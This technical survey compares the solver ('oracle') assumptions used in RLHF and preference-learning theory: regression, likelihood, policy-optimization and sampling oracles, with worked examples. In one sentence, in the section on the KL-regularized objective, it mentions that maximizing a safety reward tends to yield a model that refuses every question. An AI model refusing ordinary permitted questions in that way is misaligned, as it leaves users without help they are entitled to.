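# Which oracles may preference-learning theory assume? Regression, likelihood, policy optimization and sampling compared

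## What does a preference-learning reduction assume it can call?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons. A person, or a model used in place of one, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A training procedure then adjusts the language model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants were trained partly this way. Theorists study how many comparisons a procedure needs before its output is provably close to the best available.

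A preference-learning reduction usually assumes it can call a solver for some subproblem, such as finding the function that best fits all the comparisons so far. Theorists call this solver an oracle. They may count how often the procedure calls it, but they leave out how long each call runs. How useful the resulting theorem is to an engineer therefore depends on what the oracle has to do, which can be anything from ordinary curve fitting to a search for which nobody knows a fast method.

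### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model returns. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to every prompt, so a language model is a policy. Preference training starts from a reference model π_ref, which has usually already been trained on example answers. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, there are A^H possible responses, too many to list at realistic lengths.

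Most of the theory models the labeller, meaning the human or model that says which of two responses is better, with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r⋆(x,y₁)) / [exp(r⋆(x,y₁)) + exp(r⋆(x,y₂))] = σ(r⋆(x,y₁) − r⋆(x,y₂)).

Here r⋆ is the true reward function, which nobody observes, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller picks each with probability 1/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. So even when one response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the labeller picks the worse one more than a quarter of the time.

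The Bradley-Terry model remains the common starting point, but it assumes that preferences are transitive: a labeller who tends to prefer A to B and B to C must tend to prefer A to C. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that human choices break this rule. They also cite the accuracy of around 70% that fitted Bradley-Terry models reach in practice, but this is weak evidence, since labeller noise alone could produce it. Under the formula, with rewards in [0,1], even someone who knew r⋆ exactly would predict at most 73% of comparisons correctly. The evidence against transitivity is more serious. Ye and colleagues let the probability of preferring one response to another be any function of the two responses. They then seek a policy that no other policy beats (a Nash equilibrium), which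 requires a different solver.

Only differences of rewards enter the formula. Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, so c(x) cannot be identified from any number of labels. This doesn't affect the policies defined below, but it matters for a procedure that ranks reward functions by how much reward they predict, because adding a constant can raise the prediction without worsening the fit. Chen and colleagues remove the problem by subtracting the average reward of a fixed comparison policy.

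The learner chooses a reward function from a given set of candidates, called the reward class. A simple reward class contains the linear functions r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, where φ turns a prompt x and response y into a list of d numbers and θ holds d adjustable weights. Another contains every function that a neural network of a given architecture can compute. The problem is realizable if we assume that r⋆ belongs to the class and agnostic if we don't.

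### What the trained model should maximize

Chasing reward alone goes wrong in a familiar way. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the case of a safety reward, whose maximizer tends to refuse every question. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

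The first average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The weight β sets the price. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model, which is what a developer wants if the good responses are ones the reference model seldom produces. (Notation is a trap here: Xiong and colleagues write η for β, while Ye and colleagues write η for 1/β.)

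For a given reward r, one policy maximizes this objective exactly. It is the Gibbs policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

It reweights the reference model, multiplying each response's probability by an exponential in its reward and then dividing by Z so that the total comes to 1. *EXACT* (2026) contains a short proof with Lagrange multipliers. Another route is to solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective. For any policy π, on a single prompt, that gives

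J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π is the Gibbs policy π_r. Any other policy falls short of the optimal value by β times its divergence from π_r. Adding a prompt-dependent shift c(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so π_r does not change.

Z in the formula is a sum over every possible response, so the formula does not guarantee that we can compute with π_r, or sample from it, in reasonable time.

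### Reductions and the solvers they call

A reduction is an algorithm that solves one problem by calling a solver for another. In a contextual bandit problem, for example, a learner sees a context, picks an action and observes the reward for that action only. RLHF has this form, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) reduces this problem, including the need to explore, to online regression, the task of predicting numbers one after another, which statisticians already knew well. Its algorithm can call any online regression procedure and needs no more running time or memory than that procedure.

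Without an oracle, an algorithm often had to enumerate its candidate functions. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) notes that Exp4, a classic algorithm with the best possible dependence on data, takes time proportional to the number of candidates, which makes it impractical for a class with a trillion members. The paper's own algorithms instead assume a solver that takes any weighted set of examples and returns the candidate with the smallest squared error. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general rule that an algorithm may access its function classes only through standard optimization routines, never by listing their members.

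Such a solver is a computational oracle. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes polynomially many calls to the oracle and runs in polynomial time, excluding the work inside the oracle. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) makes this precise by counting each call as time proportional to the length of its input, so the running time includes writing down a dataset but not finding the best fit to it.

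There are two reasons for the convention. First, counting arithmetic operations is not very informative when the class is a set of neural networks, a point that Huang, Li and colleagues make about reinforcement learning in general in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026). Second, gradient descent often finds good fits in practice, though no theorem guarantees that it will. But access to an oracle is still an assumption, as Rohatgi and Foster stress, and the computation an oracle requires depends on the class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts linear models, where the oracle is ridge regression and takes little computation, with neural networks, where it is gradient descent on a non-convex loss.

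An oracle's definition also needs to specify its accuracy. Huang and colleagues define a supervised-learning oracle as one that returns a candidate whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. They measure an algorithm's use of the oracle by the number of calls and the smallest ε that any call requires. Many papers instead assume an exact optimum. There is also no standard set of oracles. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) uses a regression oracle and a sampling oracle, while *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) combines regression with a solver that picks the best action. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) complains that almost every new algorithm in one much-studied branch of reinforcement learning comes with its own set of oracles.

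### The labeller is something else

Many papers also use the word "oracle" for the source of the comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the "preference oracle" is a proxy for a human rater. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) has a "training oracle", which may be a pool of annotators or a learned reward model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses "oracle complexity" for the total workload of the human evaluators, although a computer scientist would expect the term to mean almost the opposite. *AERO* (November 2026), an experimental paper, compares methods at equal "oracle budgets", meaning equal numbers of labels, and reports the learner's computation separately.

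Some papers use "oracle" for both feedback and computation. Ye and colleagues define a General Preference Oracle, which picks the winning response by flipping a biased coin, and a Nash Equilibrium Oracle, which solves a game. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a "reward oracle" for feedback and a "sampling oracle" for computation.

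From here on, "oracle" means the assumed solver, and "labeller" means whoever judges responses. A labeller provides information about preferences that no amount of computation could replace, but a fitting oracle adds no information, because a learner with unlimited time could search the class itself. The sampling oracle of Foster and colleagues is a partial exception. Their learner knows the reference model only through sampled responses, so a call does provide information about the model, though not about the labeller's preferences.

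### One loop and the four oracles in it

Online RLHF algorithms mostly share a skeleton. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state it in nearly its barest form, and Xiong and colleagues use a version that starts from an existing dataset and buys comparisons in batches. One round goes like this:

1. Fit a reward function r̂ from the reward class to all comparisons so far. This is a call to a maximum-likelihood oracle or to a least-squares oracle.
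2. Form the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective for r̂. This is a call to a policy-optimization oracle.
3. Take a new prompt and generate two responses, one from the new policy and one from the reference model. Each draw is a call to a sampling oracle.
4. Ask the labeller which response is better, add the answer to the data, and return to step 1.

When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, step 1 uses a maximum-likelihood oracle. The oracle takes triples of a prompt x, a winning response y⁺ and a losing response y⁻, and returns the reward function r in the class that maximizes the sum of log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), which is the log-probability of the observed outcomes.

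Least squares needs numerical targets, while likelihood needs only the winner of each comparison. Papers get these numbers in different ways. Foster and colleagues have the labeller score each response, then choose the reward function whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the differences in scores. Wang and colleagues use comparisons but ask about the same pair many times. If the first response wins 73 times out of 100, inverting σ gives an estimated reward gap of about 1, which is then used in a squared-error fit. The fit looks easier, but this second method requires extra labels.

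In step 2, Xiong and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle", which takes a reward function and returns the Gibbs policy. If the oracle returns a network that anyone can run, step 3 is routine. If it returns the formula for π_r, the hard part is sampling a response from that formula, which requires another oracle. Foster and colleagues therefore distinguish two strengths of sampling oracle. A weak one samples only from the reference model, which any language model can do by generating text. A strong one samples from any policy in the class. In step 3, the first response apparently needs the strong oracle, and the second needs the weak one.

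Steps 1 and 2 can also merge. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The likelihood depends only on reward differences between two responses to the same prompt, so substituting this expression cancels β log Z(x) and leaves a fit over policies instead of reward functions. This method is direct preference optimization (DPO). A theorem built on DPO may assume one oracle where another paper assumes two. When it does, the two papers' call counts refer to different operations.

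The loop as written treats r̂ as exact. When the dataset is fixed, the usual alternative is pessimism, which replaces r̂ with a deliberately low estimate so that the policy does not exploit errors in regions the data do not cover. Optimism is usual when the learner can still collect labels. It favors the highest rewards consistent with the data, so that the learner tries responses that might be excellent and finds out whether they are.

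Wu and colleagues add neither to the loop, and they remark that the confidence bounds behind both are often computationally heavy.

### Labels, samples and calls

The resources such an algorithm uses can be measured by three counts. The label count is the number of comparisons it requests, the sample count is the number of responses it generates, and the call count is the number of times it uses an oracle. In the loop above, all three grow in proportion to the number of rounds. T rounds use T labels, 2T samples, T fits and T policy optimizations, plus one sampling call for each response.

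The amount of feedback and the number of sampling calls differ once an algorithm selects which queries to make. SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, first draws many pairs from the reference model and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ from those of everything collected so far. Drawing more pairs improves the result, while the number of scores stays below a fixed limit. Their theorem bounds both the number of scores and the number of sampling calls. It does not give a comparable bound for the least-squares fits, though these are a familiar problem in their linear setting.

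The method of Wang and colleagues wraps around an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm and supplies the rewards it requests. It keeps a confidence set of all reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. For each new request, it checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same reward, and it queries the labeller only if they don't. The theorem shows that the wrapped algorithm needs no more samples than the original, and that the number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward class and the accuracy required, not on how many samples the algorithm draws. Each check requires a search for the two functions in the set that disagree most, and the theorem does not count the computation this takes.

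*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) is even more explicit about the gap between data and computing requirements. Its algorithm, XPO, adds an optimistic term to DPO. To come within ε of the best policy, XPO needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε² times the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, times a factor for how varied those policies are. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that each round requires the exact minimum of an objective that the extra term makes non-convex. Xiong and colleagues aim for a polynomial number of samples, but later call their policy improvement oracle computationally intractable because there are exponentially many responses.

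The theorems still hold. A proof that bounds the number of labels typically uses only one fact about the fitted function, that it matches the data at least as well as the true function does. The proof therefore applies whether exhaustive search or a quick formula produced the function. But a small label bound can come with a very long search. With a trillion candidate functions, the label bound typically depends on the natural logarithm of that number, about 28, while exhaustive search has to check all trillion.

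There is a practical case for bounding the number of labels first. Foster and colleagues observe that human judgments and formal proof checks are slow or expensive, so feedback is often scarcer than computing power. The case is weaker when the labeller is a cheap model. Whatever the labels cost, a reader who wants to run the algorithm also needs the other counts and some reason to believe the solver works.

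### A twenty-token example

We can compare the oracles on equal terms in a toy problem with one prompt. A response is a string of 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible responses. The reference model is uniform over these responses. Rewards lie in [0,1] and β = 0.05, so the exponent r/β in the Gibbs policy ranges from 0 to 20.

The problem comes with two alternative rewards:

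- **Reward A** is 1 for a single hidden response and 0 for all the others. It follows the pattern of a construction by Foster and colleagues, in which one response that the reference model rarely produces carries the high reward.
- **Reward B** is the fraction of tokens equal to 1. A response with thirteen 1s earns 0.65, and only the string of twenty 1s earns the full reward.

In both cases exactly one response is best, with a reward of 1, but the labeller's answers differ. Under A, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either of two responses that both miss the hidden one. Under B, changing a single token from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.05, and a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the improved string 51.2% of the time. A laptop can list all the responses and so check any oracle's output by brute force, though each additional token doubles the list.

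## What would make an assumed solver legitimate?

Brute force can replace an oracle only in toy problems like the twenty-token one, so a theorem that assumes a solver is useful only if there is some other reason to expect that solver to exist. Theorists give four kinds of reason. Some point out that people already solve such problems in practice, or that anyone who could do the whole task would have the oracle anyway. Some prefer an oracle that minimizes one loss over one class, with nothing nested inside. Others ask for a proof that the oracle runs in polynomial time in at least one case of interest. An oracle often passes some of these tests and fails others. Most of this debate took place in online learning and reinforcement learning, before anyone applied it to RLHF.

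### Do people solve it in practice?

Dann and colleagues rely mainly on practice. Their version of oracle-efficiency allows calls to three solvers:

- Least squares over value functions, which predict how much reward will follow from a given situation.
- Cost-sensitive classification, which takes a list of observations with a cost for each possible action, and returns the policy in a given class whose average cost is lowest, up to a small error.
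- A linear-programming oracle, which maximizes a weighted sum of a value function's outputs at chosen points, subject to limits on other such sums.

Cost-sensitive classification is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP. Dann and colleagues still assume a solver for it. The problem reduces to binary classification, which has many practical algorithms, and earlier algorithms for contextual bandits and imitation learning had already used such solvers successfully.

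The test is meant to rule out enumeration, which is also why *Interactive Machine Learning* asks for "reasonable" oracle models. But the test rules out little else. Rohatgi and Foster complain that theorists have mostly used oracle-efficiency as a yes-or-no label, which separates reasonable algorithms from exhaustive search but doesn't rank the oracles that the reasonable algorithms use.

A more serious weakness is that the practical evidence comes from natural data. Deep learning's success seems to depend on properties of such data that nobody has written down, as *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* points out. A reduction often builds its own datasets, with computed labels and chosen weights. If gradient descent fits human comparisons of chat answers well, that is decent evidence for an oracle that receives only such comparisons, but much weaker evidence for the same oracle on a reduction's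 artificial data.

### Would solving the task supply the oracle?

The necessity test goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (2005). They study someone who chooses an option every day, such as a route to work, and learns only afterwards how long each street took. The aim is a total travel time close to that of the best single route in hindsight. The number of routes can be exponential in the size of the map, so keeping a score for each one is too slow. But finding the best route for known travel times is an ordinary shortest-path problem. Kalai and Vempala take a solver for this offline problem as their oracle.

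Following the solver's answer on the total losses so far can go badly. Suppose two options have losses of 0 and 1/2 on the first day, and then losses that alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The option with the lower total is always the one about to lose 1, so this method loses 1 every day after the first, about twice the loss of either fixed option. Kalai and Vempala add random noise to the totals before each call, which makes the choice hard to exploit. Over T days, the method's loss exceeds the best fixed option's by an amount that grows only as √T. A lazy version has the same expected loss, provided the daily losses don't react to the algorithm's choices, and typically needs only on the order of √T calls.

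They defend the oracle in a footnote by arguing that an efficient online algorithm would yield an efficient approximate offline solver. If the online algorithm faces the same costs repeatedly, its average cost must approach the lowest cost of any option. Some of the options it picks must therefore be nearly optimal, which approximately solves the offline problem. Assuming the oracle therefore rules out no problem that an efficient online algorithm could have solved.

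This is a strong defense, but it doesn't address speed. If the task is intractable, an oracle that the task requires may be intractable too. The footnote also delivers only an approximate solver. That is harmless when a bit more computation shrinks the error, but for many problems the best known algorithm is off by a fixed factor α. For these, Kalai and Vempala could in general only guarantee a loss within a factor of roughly α^T of the best after T rounds. With a solver that is 1% off, that factor is about 21,000 after 1,000 rounds. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* later resolved the problem with a different reduction, which keeps the total loss close to α times that of the best fixed choice and makes only logarithmically many calls per round. Whether an imperfect solver is good enough therefore depends on the reduction as well as on the solver.

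### One loss, one class, nothing nested

A least-squares fit minimizes one loss over one fixed class. Some reinforcement-learning oracles are far more elaborate, such as one that chooses a representation of the data to minimize prediction error against the worst possible target function, which puts a maximization inside a minimization. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* objects that such problems pose theoretical and practical difficulties that plain minimization doesn't. Constraints can also be a warning sign. Rohatgi and Foster list an oracle that searches, among all functions that fit the data to within ε, for one that disagrees most with a given function. Searching an RLHF confidence set is a problem of the same form.

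This test is an unreliable guide to difficulty, though it is appealing because anyone can apply it by reading the oracle's definition. Cost-sensitive classification passes even though it is NP-hard. The linear-programming oracle of Dann and colleagues fails because it allows constraints, yet for linear value functions it is a standard linear program with fast and provably correct solvers. Huang and colleagues avoid the question of form by ranking several reinforcement-learning oracles by the number of supervised-learning calls each would take.

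### Polynomial time somewhere

The last test is whether the oracle provably runs in polynomial time in at least one nontrivial case. Dann and colleagues use the tabular case, where there are few enough observations to list. Cost-sensitive classification is then easy, because it only requires adding up the costs of each action for each observation and choosing the action with the lowest total. Least squares can also be solved separately for each observation, and the linear-programming oracle becomes a linear program with one variable per observation.

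This test seems easy to pass, but Dann and colleagues used it to prove that a well-known algorithm, OLIVE, is not oracle-efficient. OLIVE needs few samples in a wide range of problems, and at the time it was the only algorithm known to do so when hidden states change at random. In each round, it searches jointly for the value function and policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to constraints from all earlier rounds. Dann and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard even in the tabular case. Each of the three solvers runs in polynomial time there, so OLIVE cannot be implemented with polynomially many calls to them unless P = NP. The search also fails the necessity test, because older algorithms already learn tabular problems in polynomial time without it.

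*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* claims, more optimistically, that elimination algorithms of this type are typically oracle-efficient when their regression subproblems are convex, as in ridge regression. This seems to conflict with the theorem. A table is a linear class with one weight per entry, so ridge regression on it is easy, but OLIVE's search is still hard.

The tabular case is not much use for preference learning, since even the twenty-token problem needs a table with a million rows. Linear rewards are the natural substitute, but one has to check each oracle separately, because a fast fitting oracle for linear rewards does not imply a fast policy-optimization oracle. Suppose the reward in the twenty-token problem has one feature for every pair of positions, equal to 1 if the two tokens differ. There are 190 pairs, so fitting the weights to comparisons is a small convex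 problem. But finding the response with the highest fitted reward means splitting 20 points into two groups so that the total weight between the groups is as large as possible. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard as the number of points grows.

### An oracle that is necessary and sufficient

For online learning, the footnote in Kalai and Vempala's paper more or less settled which oracle to assume. Reinforcement learning had no such agreement, and Rohatgi and Foster looked for a minimal oracle, one both necessary and sufficient for the task.

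The setting is a Block Markov decision process (Block MDP). An agent acts for H steps and receives a rich observation, such as a camera image, at each step. Each observation comes from one of only a few hidden states, such as which room the agent is in, and a function called the decoder maps the observation to that state. The learner knows a class of candidate decoders but not which one is right. It must explore without rewards and produce a small set of policies such that, for every hidden state, one of them reaches it with almost the highest possible probability.

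The paper compares two regression oracles. **One-context regression** takes pairs (x, y), where x is an observation and y is 0 or 1. The probability that y = 1 depends only on the hidden state behind x, and the oracle returns a predictor of that probability with a small mean squared error. **Two-context regression** takes two observations at a time, and the probability that y = 1 depends on both hidden states.

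*Two-context regression is sufficient.* The algorithm builds a dataset of real transitions, labelled 1, and fake ones, labelled 0, in which the second observation comes from a separate episode. It uses the best predictor of these labels to estimate how likely each transition is compared with a fixed baseline. If two observations have the same likelihoods from every starting observation and action, the algorithm can treat them as the same place. It then trains a policy to reach each place by rewarding arrival there. The total time is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the number of hidden states and the accuracy required.

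*It is also necessary.* The proof reverses the earlier argument and uses an exploration solver to solve regression. It turns each data point (x₁, x₂, y) into a two-step game. The agent sees x₁ and picks a number a between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − (a − y)² it moves on to x₂, and otherwise it lands in a dead end. Suppose y equals 1 in 70% of the cases that look alike to the agent and 0 in the rest. Always playing a = 1 gets through 70% of the time, while a = 0.7 gets through 79% of the time, the best possible rate. An agent that reaches a hidden state as often as it can has therefore learned to predict y for the data points that lead there. The exploration solver returns such a policy for every hidden state, and a further regression, on x₂ alone, determines which policy's prediction to use. The proof needs the mild condition that every candidate decoder in the class recognizes two extra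 states.

A simpler oracle is enough if the learner has reset access, meaning it can return to any earlier observation and continue from there. It can hold the starting point fixed and collect many next observations. Instead of predicting whether x₂ followed x₁, it can predict whether an observation came from, say, starting point 17 or from one of the others. The answer depends only on the hidden state behind that one observation, so one-context regression can handle it. Rohatgi and Foster show that a noiseless version of one-context regression is also necessary, so they call the oracle nearly minimal.

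These results depend on the setting. In a somewhat broader family of problems, Rohatgi and Foster find a decoder class for which one-context regression takes polynomial time but exploration, even with resets, is as hard as breaking certain lattice-based cryptography.

Neither result carries over to RLHF. The running times are polynomial in the number of actions, and if a whole response counts as one action, the twenty-token problem has over a million. Making each token an action doesn't help. The observation is then the prefix written so far, and two prefixes with the same hidden state would need the same distribution over next prefixes. Adding a token to different prefixes gives different strings, so every prefix needs its own hidden state, and there are 524,288 prefixes of nineteen tokens alone. The theorems also leave out comparisons and the KL penalty. The method does carry over, and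 preference learning could use a theorem that starts from a precisely stated task and establishes whether a solver for it would give you the oracle.

### Nothing useful to ask

Theorists already knew that one-context regression was necessary for learning in Block MDPs, so it was the obvious candidate for a minimal oracle. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that it is not sufficient, because a regression oracle needs labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm is not given labels for the hidden states and has to make its own.

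An algorithm can use a regression oracle to learn about hidden states by comparing actions. If turning left and turning right lead to different states, it can label each observation by the action that came before it, and a regression on these labels reveals something about the states. Golowich and colleagues construct problems where this fails. Every sequence of actions fixed in advance leads to the same distribution over hidden states, and the observations are in effect encrypted, so an efficient algorithm can't read the state off them either. Any label the algorithm can compute is then essentially unrelated to the hidden state, so the oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything the algorithm couldn't have worked out itself. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an algorithm with access to this oracle needs either exponential time or answers with exponentially small error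 to solve these problems.

Using a different cryptographic assumption, they also find that without any oracle, exploration can take longer than regression by any fixed polynomial factor. In a simplified version of the proof, exploration is harder because an explorer has to compare two noisy observations with each other, while a regression learner compares one noisy observation with a label. Comparing two noisy observations compounds the noise, so if each is wrong 49% of the time, the comparison is wrong 49.98% of the time.

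In RLHF the labeller supplies the labels, which removes the problem only for responses that somebody has generated. Suppose the reward is reward A from the twenty-token problem, where a single hidden response has reward 1, and both responses in each pair come from the reference model. After 1,000 comparisons there is about a 0.2% chance that the hidden response has appeared. If it hasn't, every label was a fair coin flip, and even a perfect fitting oracle has no signal to fit. These comparisons lack the needed information, whereas in the encrypted problems it is present but too hard to extract. A better regression solver would not help in either case.

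### Same name, different strength

Two papers can both assume "a regression oracle" but require it to solve problems of very different difficulty. There are at least four ways to strengthen the assumption without changing its name.

**Offline or online data.** An offline oracle has to fit the data it has received, while an online oracle has to predict well on the next input, even if an adversary chooses it. There are standard ways to turn online solvers into offline ones, and Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, asked whether the reverse is possible. For a finite class, both kinds of error can be as low as the logarithm of the number of functions, but plain least squares gives no useful online guarantee. The classic methods that do give one keep a separate weight for every function in the class. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that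 sees only the offline solver's outputs and the past inputs can come close to the best online error, given unlimited time. In general, it can't do so in polynomial time if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which cryptography depends). Under that assumption, there are classes with perfect offline solvers where every efficient algorithm of this kind is wrong on at least a quarter of the rounds on average.

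They also find an exception for estimating the probability of each outcome, which is what a Bradley-Terry fit does. In that case, online estimation through an offline oracle is no harder computationally than online estimation by any other means. This helps only where an efficient online method exists. The distinction between offline and online oracles is easy to miss in RLHF, because the data in the previous section's loop are adaptive: the policy that generates responses depends on earlier labels. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement-learning theory typically assumes online oracles because the data are adaptive.

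**Realizable or agnostic.** An agnostic oracle must find the best function in a class even if none fits well. This can be far harder than the realizable case, where the true function is in the class. For functions that output 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, Rohatgi and Foster give a polynomial-time algorithm for realizable one-context regression with noisy labels. The agnostic version is cryptographically hard.

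An improper oracle may return any predictor that is quick to evaluate, while a proper one must return a member of the class. Proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, and theorists think it unlikely that improper learning is NP-hard for any. Rohatgi and Foster report that almost all earlier oracle-efficient algorithms for Block MDPs needed a proper oracle. They also doubt that a proper oracle could pass the necessity test in reinforcement learning, because a solver for the task returns policies, which needn't resemble members of the class. The same doubt applies to RLHF. If the rest of the algorithm only uses the fitted reward to score responses, an improper oracle is enough, but a policy optimizer that exploits linearity needs the fitted reward to be linear.

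A learning oracle receives independent samples from a well-behaved source and has to predict well on new ones, whereas an optimization oracle has to find the best fit to any dataset, including one that no labeller would produce. Rohatgi and Foster consider this difference mostly conceptual, because a learning oracle can often replace an optimization oracle in existing algorithms. The difference matters for hardness, though, since learning can be substantially easier.

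One-context regression is the weaker kind of oracle on all four counts. The cost-sensitive classification oracle of Dann and colleagues is weaker only in being offline. It is stronger on the other three counts because it accepts arbitrary costs, does not assume that a good policy exists, and must return a policy from the class.

### A necessary oracle can still leave most of the work

The shortest-path problem is highly structured because the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its streets. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied a problem without this structure. There are N options with arbitrary costs, and an oracle returns the best option for any mixture of past days in a single time step. This oracle passes the necessity test for the same reason as before. Hazan and Koren prove that a learner still needs total time of about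 √N, up to logarithmic factors, before its average regret (its excess cost per round over the best fixed option) becomes small, and they give an algorithm that achieves this. Without the oracle, the time is about N. When the data are independent samples, the same oracle lets a learner finish in time proportional to log N. For a trillion options, √N is a million and the natural logarithm of N is about 28.

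The proof uses a hill-climbing problem on strings of bits. Each string has a hidden height, and every string except the highest has a higher neighbor that differs in a single bit. Earlier work had shown that finding out whether the greatest height is odd or even requires looking up about √N heights. Hazan and Koren build a two-player game whose value encodes the answer. When a player asks the oracle for the best reply to some strings, the oracle only has to return the highest string among them and their neighbors, so a perfectly correct oracle reveals little more than the next step uphill.

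The theorem bounds total time, including the time to write out the oracle's input, so it doesn't rule out a single call with a very large input. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) points out this gap and proves a lower bound on the number of calls for learners that must choose from the given class.

An RLHF labeller with a fixed reward function is not an adversary, so the bound doesn't apply to the basic Bradley-Terry loop. Learning from general preferences is closer to the adversarial setting, because the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, and Hazan and Koren prove the same √N bound for approximately solving two-player zero-sum games with best-reply oracles. If the strategies are the responses in the twenty-token problem, √N is 1,024. At 100 tokens it is about 10¹⁵. Their game has no KL penalty, and its payoffs don't resemble anyone's preferences, so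 the games in RLHF may well be easier. But a fast solver for best replies doesn't by itself justify assuming a Nash equilibrium oracle.

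## Is least-squares regression a mild assumption?

For linear rewards, least squares does about as well as any oracle can on the tests of the previous section. Bandit theorists have built a family of algorithms on it, including one that learns from comparisons. But counting oracle calls leaves out some of the computation. These algorithms go through every available action in every round, which is infeasible when the actions are whole responses. Each oracle call may also be slow for neural networks. Nobody has proved in general that a fast solver exists, and for some small networks, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that there isn't one.

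### The guarantee

In round t, an online regression oracle receives an input z_t (a context and an action), outputs a prediction ŷ_t, and then sees the outcome y_t. Foster and Rakhlin assume that for every sequence of inputs and outcomes,

Σ_t (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min_f Σ_t (f(z_t) − y_t)² ≤ Reg_Sq(T),

where f ranges over the given class. The left side is the oracle's extra squared error compared with the best function in hindsight. Reg_Sq(T) is a known bound, and it's useful only if it grows more slowly than T. An offline oracle instead minimizes the second sum over a finished dataset. The online oracle only has to output numbers, which needn't come from any function in the class.

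If the class contains the true mean f⋆, it is enough for the sum of (ŷ_t − f⋆(z_t))² to stay below Reg_Sq(T), which is a weaker guarantee. Random noise in the outcomes then doesn't add to the oracle's measured error. The guarantee must still hold for any sequence of inputs, because the data are adaptive.

### From classification to regression

Earlier bandit algorithms called a cost-sensitive classification oracle and had the great advantage of working in the agnostic case. Foster and Rakhlin object that cost-sensitive classification is intractable even for simple classes, so implementations use heuristics. The oracle is also offline, and the algorithms keep the whole dataset in memory, repeatedly augmenting it and passing it back.

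Regression avoids much of this trouble for simple classes. Squared error changes smoothly with a model's weights, which suits gradient descent, whereas a policy's loss jumps when a small change in its weights changes which action it chooses. Foster and Rakhlin also point to experiments in which the algorithm from *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* typically did better than classification-based ones.

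In exchange, the theory requires realizability, at least approximately. If the best function in the class is off by up to ε, the regret bound grows by a term of order εT√K, where K is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1 per round before constant factors, and more data doesn't reduce it.

### One round of SquareCB

SquareCB, the algorithm of Foster and Rakhlin, first obtains a predicted reward ŷ_a for each of the K actions. Let b be the action with the highest prediction. Every other action gets the probability

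p_a = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷ_a)),

and b gets whatever is left. Abe and Long proposed this rule, called inverse gap weighting, for linear rewards in 1999. The parameter γ controls how strongly the algorithm favors the action that looks best.

Suppose there are three actions with predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ = 20. The second action's predicted reward is 0.2 below the best, so its probability is 1/(3 + 20 × 0.2), or about 0.14. The third is 0.5 below the best, so its probability is 1/(3 + 20 × 0.5), or about 0.08. The first action gets the remaining 0.78.

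If the predictions are correct, exploration lowers expected reward by about 0.07 in this round. If the third action would actually earn 1.0, the expected shortfall rises to 0.21, but the algorithm picks that action in one round out of 13, and the oracle then receives an outcome far above its prediction. A greedy learner would lose 0.2 in every round and never correct the error, because its prediction for the action it keeps choosing is right.

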